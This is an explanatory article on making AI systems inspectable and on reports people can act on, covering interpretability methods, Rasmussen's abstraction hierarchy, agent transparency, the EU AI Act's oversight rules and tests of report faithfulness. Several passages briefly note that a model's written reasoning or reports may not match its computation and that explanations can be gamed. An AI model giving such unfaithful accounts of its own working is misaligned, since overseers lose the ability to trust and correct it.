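# Building AI systems that people can inspect and that report in terms of human goals

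## What is an inspection handle?

An inspection handle is a point in an AI system where a person can read a meaningful state and, in the stronger form, change that state with a predictable effect. A report is what the system shows a person about its own operation, in words, numbers or pictures. Engineers design both into ordinary machines. Today's leading AI systems, however, are neural networks, whose inner workings come from an automatic training procedure that provides no built-in way to read them. Some researchers build tools to examine a network after training, while others change the training so that the network has readable parts from the start.

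A handle is a particular place in a model. The word is descriptive here and not an established technical term. Researchers more often speak of interpretability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as how far humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a given output. Interpretability in that sense is a matter of degree and applies to a model as a whole.

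### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the resulting number on. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

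A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text its last layer produces a list of activations, h. The model also holds a list of weights of the same length, w(y), for every token y it could output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper on a language model with readable concepts built in, write the step from one to the other as

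logit(y) = h · w(y)

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A logit is therefore the raw score a model gives to one possible output before a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The formula raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits will come up often, because they are a convenient place to measure an effect: a researcher alters something inside the model and sees how far a logit moves.

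The training loss is a number for how badly the model predicts. For a model that predicts the next token it is

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

averaged over the N tokens of a text. In the three-token example, the loss at that position is 0.07 if the text really does continue with the favourite and 3.07 if it continues with the runner-up. Training consists of adjusting the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the loss.

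Nothing in that formula refers to what any unit means. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the loss, but according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they design the rules of training and not the behaviours that emerge from it. A programmer who writes heating software creates a variable and names it "room temperature". No one does this for the units of a network, and training does not reward keeping one unit for one purpose, so a trained network has no labelled parts.

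Labels are also hard to add afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, reports that many single units respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more features than a layer has units if only a few features are active at a time. On this account, the meaningful quantity is a pattern across many units, so a person who reads one unit learns little. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or just useful.

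### Reading, understanding and changing

A household thermostat shows what a network lacks. It contains a sensor whose electrical resistance falls as the room warms. Someone could open the case and measure 12.5 kilohms with a meter. They would then know the machine's state precisely, but might still have no idea whether the house will be warm by evening.

The display on the front shows the same state as "20 °C, set to 21 °C, heating on", which lets the person understand it in terms of the task. The boiler is running because the room is one degree below the target, and it will stop when the room reaches 21 °C. The dial also lets the person change the state. If they turn the target down to 18 °C, the boiler goes off, as anyone who had read the display could have predicted.

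A system can offer some of these abilities without the others. When a landlord locks a thermostat's dial, the tenants can read and understand the display but cannot change the setting. The owner of an old thermostat whose markings have worn away can change the target, but has to learn by trial and error what each position does. Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can print every activation and overwrite any of them with a line or two of code. But without understanding the activations, nobody can predict what changing them will do, so the network lacks the strong form of a handle.

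Madsen and colleagues describe interpretability as an interface through which a person inspects, understands and acts on a model's behaviour. Such an interface needs concepts, which they define as pairs of a model variable and a "semantic card". The variable is an activation or other internal quantity that helps produce the output and that someone can modify to change what the model does. The card carries a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. In the thermostat, the variable is the resistance and the card's label is "room temperature". Either half can exist without the other, since a meter can show the resistance in kilohms without indicating what it represents, and a label can be stuck on the casing without being tied to anything in the circuit.

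A system can also produce a report without having an inspection handle. For example, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read, but it may not match the computation behind the answer.

### Tools for finished models, and models built to be read

A post-hoc method is a tool that researchers apply to a finished model that wasn't trained to be explainable. Three kinds are relevant to the comparisons below.

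A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property off a model's activations. Researchers might record the activations for a few thousand sentences, half of them about the past and half about the future, train the probe to tell the halves apart, and then test it on new sentences.

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list will stand for one recognisable thing, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that there is no list of true features to check the entries against. Building these tools can take a very large effort. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public set covering every layer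 of Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, the developers stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, to study models with at most 27 billion parameters each.

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its effect on the output. The simplest method is to remove one word and compare the logits. If removing "superb" lowers the logit for "positive review" from 3.1 to 0.4, "superb" scores 2.7. The widely used methods LIME and SHAP make many altered copies of an input and estimate the scores from the model's outputs.

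Built-in interpretability means a design in which the parts a person reads are parts the model computes with. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, uses the test of whether the readable part lies on the path of the computation, so that modifying it directly alters the output. An ordinary thermometer hanging next to a thermostat would fail this test. It is a good way to learn the temperature, and its reading usually matches the thermostat's, but it isn't connected to the boiler, so moving its needle doesn't change the heating.

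The simplest built-in designs are decades old. A generalised additive model predicts with a sum,

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

in which each f is a curve that depends on one input only. In a model of hospital risk, one curve might belong to age and another to blood pressure. A doctor can plot the age curve, see that it dips implausibly at 80, and redraw it, knowing exactly how much every prediction will shift. Each curve is a handle in the strong form. The price is that a sum of separate curves cannot express much, and Gao and colleagues judge such models insufficient for complex language tasks.

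The border between the two approaches is not sharp. Some built-in designs include a side channel, a path by which unnamed information reaches the output without passing through the readable parts. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as built-in, but grant that their explanations match the computation less closely. A post-hoc tool can also turn up a real handle, as when a researcher uses one to find a pattern of activations, changes the pattern and sees the output respond. But a feature that a post-hoc tool finds may play no part in the behaviour of interest, so someone still has to test whether it does. In a built-in design, the wiring ensures that the part is used, and what remains to be checked is whether its label is accurate.

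Post-hoc tools have the advantage of working on existing models, including the strongest ones. A built-in design usually requires new training, and its designers have to decide in advance what should be readable. The two approaches can also be used together. OpenAI presents its work on training more readable networks as a complement to post-hoc analysis, and Gao and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to stress-test built-in designs.

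### How the aim took shape

People wanted inspectable AI systems before the current models existed. In August 2013, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out what it called a common view. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and looking inside allows further checks, up to mathematical proof that the system meets a specification. But many of the most useful AI methods, including neural networks, are the hardest to inspect. Logic-based systems, in which people write the knowledge and the rules of reasoning as explicit statements, are easier to inspect.

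MIRI then questioned this view in three ways. First, 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities), but it is far from clear that 100,000 rules are easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. Second, MIRI doubted that belonging to the "logical" family reliably predicts transparency, since either kind of system can express a probabilistic model of the world. MIRI adds in a footnote that a Bayesian network whose hundreds of nodes match no human idea need not be clearer than a large neural network. Third, MIRI asked how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the user interface. To show that interfaces matter, it cites Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that US forces shot down partly because of an unclear display in a warship's missile system.

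Readers debated these points in the comments on a companion forum post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One objected that people can ask a Bayesian network about X only if a node means exactly X and somebody knows which node that is. Another replied that such networks answer many questions that correspond to no single node. One reader argued that a legible system can make its inspectors careless, because reviewers who see a function named for one job stop testing for other jobs it has since acquired. The reply was that outside testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a common sorting program runs fast on a thousand random lists but very slowly on a few rare ones, which an attacker can work out from the code. Both sides have a point, and the worry about labels is stronger for neural networks, where a label is usually someone's hypothesis about a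 part that nobody wrote.

By January 2017 the aim had become a list of research topics. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, which Richard Mallah compiled for the Future of Life Institute for a conference, included a section on monitoring. It covered ways for people to learn what an agent (a system that acts in pursuit of a goal) is doing, why, and what alternatives it has considered. The topics included transparent models and techniques for inspecting them, such as showing an agent's most likely next actions. Under "situational awareness", Mallah proposed showing people the context as the agent represents it, with the top reasons for its recent and upcoming decisions. He also proposed protected audit trails, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people could reconstruct a decision afterwards. Another topic was "report sufficiency", or how to tell people enough without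 overwhelming them. Mallah also warned that explanations can themselves become a target for gaming.

Methods for building inspectable language models have advanced since then. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues sorts them into five families: functional transparency (computations with a readable mathematical form, such as the additive model), concept alignment (internal variables tied to human concepts), representational decomposability (separate parts of the internal state for separate factors), explicit modularization (distinct modules, with a router that selects among them) and latent sparsity induction (training that leaves few connections or units active). The families overlap, and the survey classifies each method by its main mechanism.

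All five families concern the inside of the model, where the handles are. The classification leaves out audit trails, situational awareness and the right length of a report, which took up much of Mallah's list, so a design could belong to one of the families and still give its operator no useful information. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers mostly evaluate these designs by proxy measures such as sparsity or modularity, and that a model can score well on those while its parts still have no stable meaning to a person.

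## What should a system report, and to whom?

Control-room engineers have worked on this question for longer than AI researchers have. Power station operators can have hundreds of readings and still misunderstand what the plant is doing. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an operator told the US Congress about a gauge that had shown a high water level in part of the cooling system. He had taken this to mean that the system held too much water, when the reactor was losing water. He had interpreted the gauge using emergency procedures that were designed for other kinds of accident.

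Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, quoted this testimony in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) while explaining how people understand complicated machines. He drew on records of computer repairers and plant operators thinking aloud as they worked. These workers described the same machine in several ways, from its purpose down to its materials, and moved between these descriptions as they reasoned. Rasmussen arranged the descriptions in five levels, which he called the abstraction hierarchy.

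### The abstraction hierarchy

The top level, functional purpose, is what the system is for. Abstract function, one level down, is the flow and balance of the quantities that the purpose depends on, such as mass, energy or information. Generalised function covers standard processes such as cooling or feedback control, without reference to the equipment used. Physical function is what each piece of equipment does, in electrical, mechanical or chemical terms. Physical form, at the bottom, is the equipment's appearance, material and location.

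A hypothetical AI system allocates hospital beds. At two in the afternoon, a patient with a broken hip is waiting in the emergency department. The ward's only free bed is in a single room, and the system recommends keeping it empty until the evening. The table describes this recommendation at each level, with a power station for comparison. Rasmussen wrote about physical plant, so the two lowest levels need some adapting for software.

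| Level | Power station | Bed allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply electricity safely | Get each patient into a suitable bed in time, without spreading infection |
| Abstract function | Balance of mass and energy | Single rooms tonight: 1 free now + 0 more by morning − 1 patient likely to need one = 0 to spare |
| Generalised function | Cooling, heat transfer, feedback control | Forecasting needs, ranking patients, matching patients to beds |
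| Physical function | A pump pushes water through a pipe | A neural network reads the emergency department's records and gives one patient a 70% probability of having flu |
| Physical form | The pump's size, material and location | Weights and activations in a server's memory; unit 212 of layer 9 has the value 3.82 |

Each level gives the reason for the level below and the means of achieving the level above. The network estimates who has flu so that the system can forecast how many patients will need a single room. Without that forecast, the hospital may run out of single rooms overnight, and an infectious patient may end up in a shared bay. In the other direction, the hospital avoids spreading infection by keeping enough single rooms free, and it uses the forecast to know how many are enough. The blog post *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (Surfing Complexity, 2022) describes this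 structure as ends at the top and means at the bottom.

Suppose the ward manager asks why the room is empty and the screen shows "unit 212 of layer 9 = 3.82". An engineer could confirm that this is true, but it doesn't help the manager decide whether to overrule the system. A more useful report would be "Keeping this room for a patient who probably has flu. No other single room will be free before morning." The manager may know that the patient's test has just come back negative, or that the next ward has a spare room, and can act on either fact. A report is relevant to a person's goal if it could change what they do about that goal.

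Shortening the low-level report wouldn't make it relevant. A list of the ten largest activations would help the manager no more than a list of all of them. Rasmussen points out that moving up a level removes detail but also adds information about how the parts work together, which comes from the purpose of the system. The levels also don't match one to one. Many physical arrangements can serve the same purpose, so a clerk with a whiteboard could keep the same room free for the same reason. One arrangement can also serve many purposes. For example, the hospital could use the same network to forecast its drug orders.

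This creates a difficulty for neural networks that power stations mostly avoid. Somebody chose each pump in a power station for a reason, so the designers can describe the middle levels before anyone builds the plant. Engineers have written specifications this way, and *Rasmussen's legacy*, a 2017 paper, discusses applying the hierarchy to system requirements. The developers of a neural network supply the purpose and the hardware, and training fills in most of what lies between. Someone therefore has to design the middle levels into the network or reconstruct them after training.

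The lower levels matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose no flu patient arrives and the room stands empty for three nights. To find out why, an engineer starts from the purpose and works down. The room count is right, but the forecast is too high because the network is giving high flu probabilities to patients who have recovered. The feed of laboratory results stopped on Sunday, so the network is treating old positive tests as current. The engineer can then explain the failure in the other direction, from the broken feed up to the waiting patient. Rasmussen found in his records that people explained failures this way, from the physical cause up, but explained proper working from the purpose down. He also noted that an event counts as a fault only by reference to what the system is supposed to do, which is why the network's activations alone don't show that Sunday's data is wrong.

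*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, a peer-reviewed paper, uses examples from power plants to argue that Rasmussen defined the hierarchy's levels and the links between them too vaguely. It also objects to fixing the number of levels in advance. The bed allocator example shows the same vagueness. The table lists ranking patients by need as a generalised function, but someone could reasonably call it an abstract function, since it sets the priorities that the hospital has to balance. It is probably best to use the five levels to find missing answers, without expecting every system to divide neatly into five.

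### Displays built on the hierarchy

Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente turned the hierarchy into a method for designing screens, called ecological interface design, which they described in papers around 1990. The method also uses Rasmussen's earlier division of human behaviour into three kinds, which he illustrated with a flowmeter. An operator holding the flow at a set point watches the needle and corrects continuously, without much thought, which is skill-based behaviour. If the valve is closed and the needle is off its resting position, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter, which is rule-based behaviour. If the needle is still off after that, the operator has no rule to follow and must reason about the plant, which may have a leak. Rasmussen calls this knowledge-based behaviour. The operators at Three Mile Island were stuck at rule-based behaviour. One of them testified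 that they were searching for the right procedure and that nobody had written it.

Ecological interface design has a principle for each kind of behaviour. People should be able to act directly on what they see. Each visual cue should correspond consistently to one real constraint in the work. The display should show the whole hierarchy, so that people can reason about a situation that no rule covers. A screen for the bed allocator might draw tonight's single rooms as slots and the expected patients as blocks, so that a shortage appears as a block without a slot. The manager could drag the hip patient into the empty slot and see the flu patient's block lose its place. Opening that block would show the forecast, then the test behind it. Vicente and others later tested displays based on these principles with people controlling a simulated pair of water reservoirs.

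The method is easiest to apply where the constraints are firm and known. Water and heat obey conservation laws, so a display can show an imbalance that the designers never anticipated. The speed at which patients recover doesn't follow simple arithmetic the way bed counts do. Nobody has a list of the constraints to draw for a language model that writes both contracts and computer code.

### Reporting on an agent's plans

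An AI agent also acts over time and may change its plans, so people need to follow what it is doing as well as understand the work. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of agent transparency for this purpose in 2014. They based it on an account of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Chen and colleagues derived three levels of information that an agent should provide:

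1. **What it is doing and intends to do.** "Holding the single room until 18:00 for a patient who may need isolation."
2. **Why.** "A patient in the emergency department has flu symptoms and is waiting for a test. No other single room will be free before morning."
3. **What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.** "70% likely that the patient will need the room. If not, the hip patient will have waited up to four hours longer for nothing."

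The last of these is easy to leave out and often matters most. A manager who sees only the first two might accept the recommendation. A manager who also sees a 30% chance of wasting four hours might put the hip patient in the room and phone the next ward. The model specifies what kinds of information to report but not the vocabulary. An agent could answer all three questions in terms of activations, so its designers still need something like Rasmussen's hierarchy to choose the right level of description. The second question also assumes that the agent has reasons it can report. Some agents compute with separate goals that they can cite, but in others a person has to infer the reasons from a trained network.

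Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design (2014) for teamwork between people and robots. The method starts by listing who depends on whom for each part of a task, then derives the interface from that list. It has three general requirements. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them, and directability means each can influence what the other does.

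These requirements closely resemble the reading, understanding and changing that make up an inspection handle. Chen's model lacks one of them, directability. Without it, an allocator could explain its plans to the manager very well but give the manager no way to change them. Johnson and colleagues also apply the requirements in both directions. If a nurse closes a bed for cleaning, the allocator must be able to find out, or its next report will be wrong.

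### Engineers, operators, auditors and patients

The ward manager is only one of the people who need to know about the system. Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, argues that designers should assess an AI system relative to a particular class of operators. With industrial robots, for example, skilled engineers change what a robot does, while day-to-day operators watch it carry out predictable movements and can halt it from a safe area. The two groups need different displays because their jobs differ.

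The hospital engineer looking for the broken laboratory feed needs timestamps, software versions and perhaps activations. The manager needs the current recommendation, the reason for it and a way to overrule it, and would lose time on anything else.

An auditor asks whether the system is acceptable over thousands of decisions. If patients over 80 wait longer than younger patients with the same needs, each decision may still come with a sensible explanation, and the pattern will be visible only in the full record. Auditors also need evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own account. Srivastava suggests requiring every AI system to support a minimal external interface that lets outsiders connect it to a simulator, give it instructions and observe its responses. An auditor could then simulate a flu outbreak and see who gets the single rooms, without knowing anything about the network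 inside the system.

The patient with the broken hip can't overrule the allocator but may want to challenge it. EU law gives some people in this position a right to an explanation. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary of the EU AI Act by the law firm Taylor Wessing, an organisation must on request explain the main elements of a decision that significantly and adversely affected someone, and the part AI played in it. The hospital can tell the manager, but not this patient, that another patient probably has flu. It may have to tell this patient only that it is keeping the room for someone with a greater clinical need for it.

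Srivastava describes a loophole in fitting reports to trained readers. If a system only has to be safe when qualified operators use it, its makers can blame any accident on poor training. Srivastava therefore proposes the stricter principle that a system must make it easy for its operators to learn to use it safely. By that standard, a report that takes six months of training to read is a poor one, even if experts find it clear.

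### Informing without overwhelming

Even a well-chosen report takes time to read. If the allocator makes 200 recommendations a day and the manager spends 90 seconds on each report, reading them takes five hours. This is the problem of report sufficiency in the 2017 research list that Richard Mallah compiled for the Future of Life Institute. Mallah suggests that a report might only need to give the major factors in a decision and what would have changed it, but he expects the best level of detail to vary with the application.

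His main proposal is that the agent should judge how important, risky or uncertain a situation is, and should record and report more when these are high. One simple way to make this precise is to show a full report only when

p × H > c

where p is the probability that the decision is wrong, H is the time people lose if it is, and c is the time it takes to read the report. A routine transfer with a 2% chance of costing someone 10 minutes has an expected loss of 0.2 minutes, less than the 1.5 minutes of reading. Holding the single room has a 30% chance of costing a patient four hours, which makes 72 minutes, so the manager should see that report.

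The weakness of such a rule is that p comes from the system, so the rule is only as good as the system's estimate of its own errors. Suppose the broken laboratory feed leads the network to put the probability of flu at 99.9%. The expected loss falls to 0.24 minutes, and the system holds the room without a full report when the manager most needs one. The hospital can limit the damage by showing the manager full reports on a random sample of "safe" decisions, and by keeping detailed logs of everything, whatever the screen displays. Mallah notes that guessing the right length in advance matters less if the report is interactive and people can ask for more detail, but only if the system has logged that detail.

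Mallah also raises the harder question of when to use a method that is easier to explain but makes less accurate decisions. He proposes that the agent could shift the balance between accuracy and interpretability according to the risk and the operator's expectations. The bed allocator, for example, might use a simple points score for disputed cases and the full network for the rest. Whether that helps patients depends on how much less accurate the score is than the network, which the hospital would have to measure.

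### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these aims legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications. It distinguishes the provider, which develops the system (in the example, a software company), from the deployer, which uses it (the hospital). The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes triage of emergency patients, so an allocator that ranks people in an emergency department may well count as high-risk, while one that only schedules planned admissions may not.

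Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. They must also describe the system's capacity to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The European Commission's web pages *Article 13* and *Article 14* give the wording as of 27 July 2026 and mark no amendments to either article.

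Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools;
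- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These duties overlap a good deal with observability and directability. They don't require built-in interpretability, and the reference to available tools allows post-hoc methods.

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, enacted the delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by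 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The articles don't define "sufficiently transparent", "effectively overseen" or "correctly interpreted". Standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft them on subjects that include transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, registered the draft on those two subjects as a new project only in March 2026 (*prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on the requirements will come later.

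Standards may not settle what a system should report and to whom, because effective oversight is hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff are aware of automation bias, but not that anyone would press the button at the right moment. Experiments measure whether overseers at work notice bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, the results may not carry over to other workplaces, and the tests may need repeating after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where its results are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards almost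 any arrangement could count as compliant.

An experiment with the bed allocator seems feasible. The hospital could feed a simulator some out-of-date test results and count how many of the resulting bad recommendations its managers catch. It would also need to check whether the allocator's reports match the computation behind its outputs, since neither article gives a test for this. A separate program could write "keeping this room for a patient who probably has flu" regardless of what the allocator had computed, and the ward manager would find it just as easy to read as an accurate report.

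## When does a report match what the system computes?

A report is faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the thing it names. Suppose the bed allocator's screen gives a patient's fever and cough as the main reason for a 70% probability of flu. Taking the fever and cough out of the calculation should lower that probability by about as much as the screen implies. If the probability barely moves, the screen has given the wrong reason, even if that reason sounds sensible to the ward manager.

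Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs turned this idea into five conditions and built the language model Steerling-8B to meet them. Each condition refers to a stated set of interventions (deliberate changes to an input or an internal variable), because a report can be right about the effect of removing one symptom but wrong about the effect of removing three at once.

### Five conditions

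| Condition | What has to be true | How the bed allocator's report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the report are part of the computation that produces the output | A separate program writes the reasons |
| Agreement | The report predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it | Removing "fever and cough" hardly changes the flu probability |
| Validity | The intervention puts the model in a kind of state that its training covered | Engineers blank out half a patient's record, and the network has never met a half-blank record |
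| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its variable carries | The variable labelled "fever and cough" also responds to the patient's age |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a set share of the output, and the report states how much is left over | Named symptoms supply 5% of the score and an unnamed remainder supplies 95% |

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what Madsen and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which means that the report is right about what the model's variables do. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means that the words fit the variables and the named variables account for enough of the model's computation to be worth reading about.

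A report can have causal faithfulness without semantic faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, a fault known as leakage. The report correctly predicts how the output will change when someone removes the variable, but a reader will attribute the whole change to sports. Interventions can't expose this mistake, because the report predicts their effects correctly. To find it, someone has to compare the label with the cases that activate the variable.

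### A prediction that passes and one that fails

Suppose the allocator's network compares a logit for "flu" with a logit of 0 for "no flu". The report splits the flu logit into a contribution from each named concept, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for:

logit = Σ contribution(concept) + remainder

For the patient in the emergency department, the report gives

0.85 = 1.1 (fever and cough) + 0.3 (flu at home) − 0.7 (vaccinated this winter) + 0.15 (remainder)

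A logit of 0.85 against 0 corresponds to a probability of 70%. The report therefore predicts that removing "fever and cough" will lower the logit by 1.1, to −0.25, and the probability to 44%. Agreement requires that

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance that the engineers choose beforehand, here 0.1. To test the prediction, an engineer sets the variable for "fever and cough" to zero and runs the network again.

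- **Pass:** the logit falls to −0.20. The observed change is −1.05, the predicted change was −1.1, and the gap of 0.05 is within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the logit falls only to 0.55. The observed change is −0.3, so the gap is 0.8, eight times the tolerance.

In the failing case, the network still puts the probability of flu at 63%. The report implies a probability below one half, so a manager who learns that the patient's cough is only asthma would expect the allocator to release the room, but the allocator would keep holding it.

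If the network computes its logit by adding up these contributions, the gap is always zero, because setting one term of a sum to zero lowers the sum by that term. The main attraction of such designs is that they meet the agreement condition by arithmetic, but for the same reason, passing the test is little evidence that the report is useful. The split "0.85 = 0.01 (fever and cough) + 0.84 (remainder)" is equally exact, yet the manager learns almost nothing from it. Requiring high coverage rules out such splits. In the original example, ignoring signs, the named concepts supply 2.1 of the 2.25 total, or 93%.

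### Information that is present but unused

Madsen and colleagues accept that a post-hoc tool can succeed in a particular case. They argue that nothing guarantees it will, because ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and does nothing to make later explanations correct.

A probe can detect a property that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small networks that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and then trained probes to tell past from present. For the simplest type of network, the probe was 82.2% accurate when the network had trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.4% accurate when it had trained on the same amount of ordinary text, compared with 50% for guessing.

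This was partly because the networks started with a ready-made list of numbers for each word, which already contained information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance. In another experiment, with artificial data, networks retained a property even when it was pure noise for their task.

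These networks were tiny by current standards, but a network of any size can contain information it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, still warns against concluding too much from finding information in a network. To learn whether a model uses tense, a researcher has to change the tense information and see whether the output changes.

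For some purposes, it is enough that information is present in a system, even if the system doesn't use it. A thermometer hanging next to a thermostat can warn a household that the pipes may freeze, even though the thermostat doesn't use its reading. Similarly, a probe can be a good alarm if it stays accurate in the conditions where people rely on it. It becomes misleading when someone presents its reading as the reason for a decision.

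### Inputs the model has never seen

Input attribution has a different weakness. A tool that removes a word or an image patch has to fill the gap, commonly with an arbitrary token or a black square. If the training data contained no such inputs, the model's response may be due more to the strange input than to the missing information.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant regions of medical scans pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still in view. Suppose that blacking out an empty corner lowers the logit for "tumour" from 2.0 to 0.5. An attribution tool would attribute 1.5 of the tumour logit to the corner, and a doctor would look there for signs of disease, though it contains none. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacked-out pixels could make LIME's explanations indistinguishable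 from random ones.

Some attribution methods use gradients instead of removing inputs. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes very slightly, so it can be near zero even when removing the input would change the output. For example, if a patient's temperature is so high that the network already gives fever a probability near 100%, a change of a tenth of a degree has almost no effect, but replacing the reading with a normal temperature might change the diagnosis.

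The problem with removal is fairly easy to fix. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on texts with some words masked, so that inputs with missing words resemble the training data. Models without this training did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always picks the most common answer. The masked training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Some image models can skip the patches that a researcher wants to remove, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* offers a correction that requires no further training of the model. Concerns about validity therefore justify checking how a tool removes parts of the input, but they are a weak reason to replace the whole model.

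### Features that change with the random seed

A seed determines the random numbers that a sparse autoencoder starts training with. If sparse autoencoders uncovered the features that a model uses, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder, once by its direction in the encoder and once by its direction in the decoder. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave the same counterpart and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

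By that rule, only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in just one autoencoder. Many of these had convincing descriptions. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. So a clear description is poor evidence that a feature would appear again in a second run.

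The usual quality scores don't establish whether a report matches what the system computes, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose main parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 for isolating known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for making targeted edits. A second test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with realistic differences in how often each one appears. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

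More training data helps to some extent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens as a reference. One trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but had only 2% of the reference's features under a strict matching rule. One trained on 50 million tokens had 29%.

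Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

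Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

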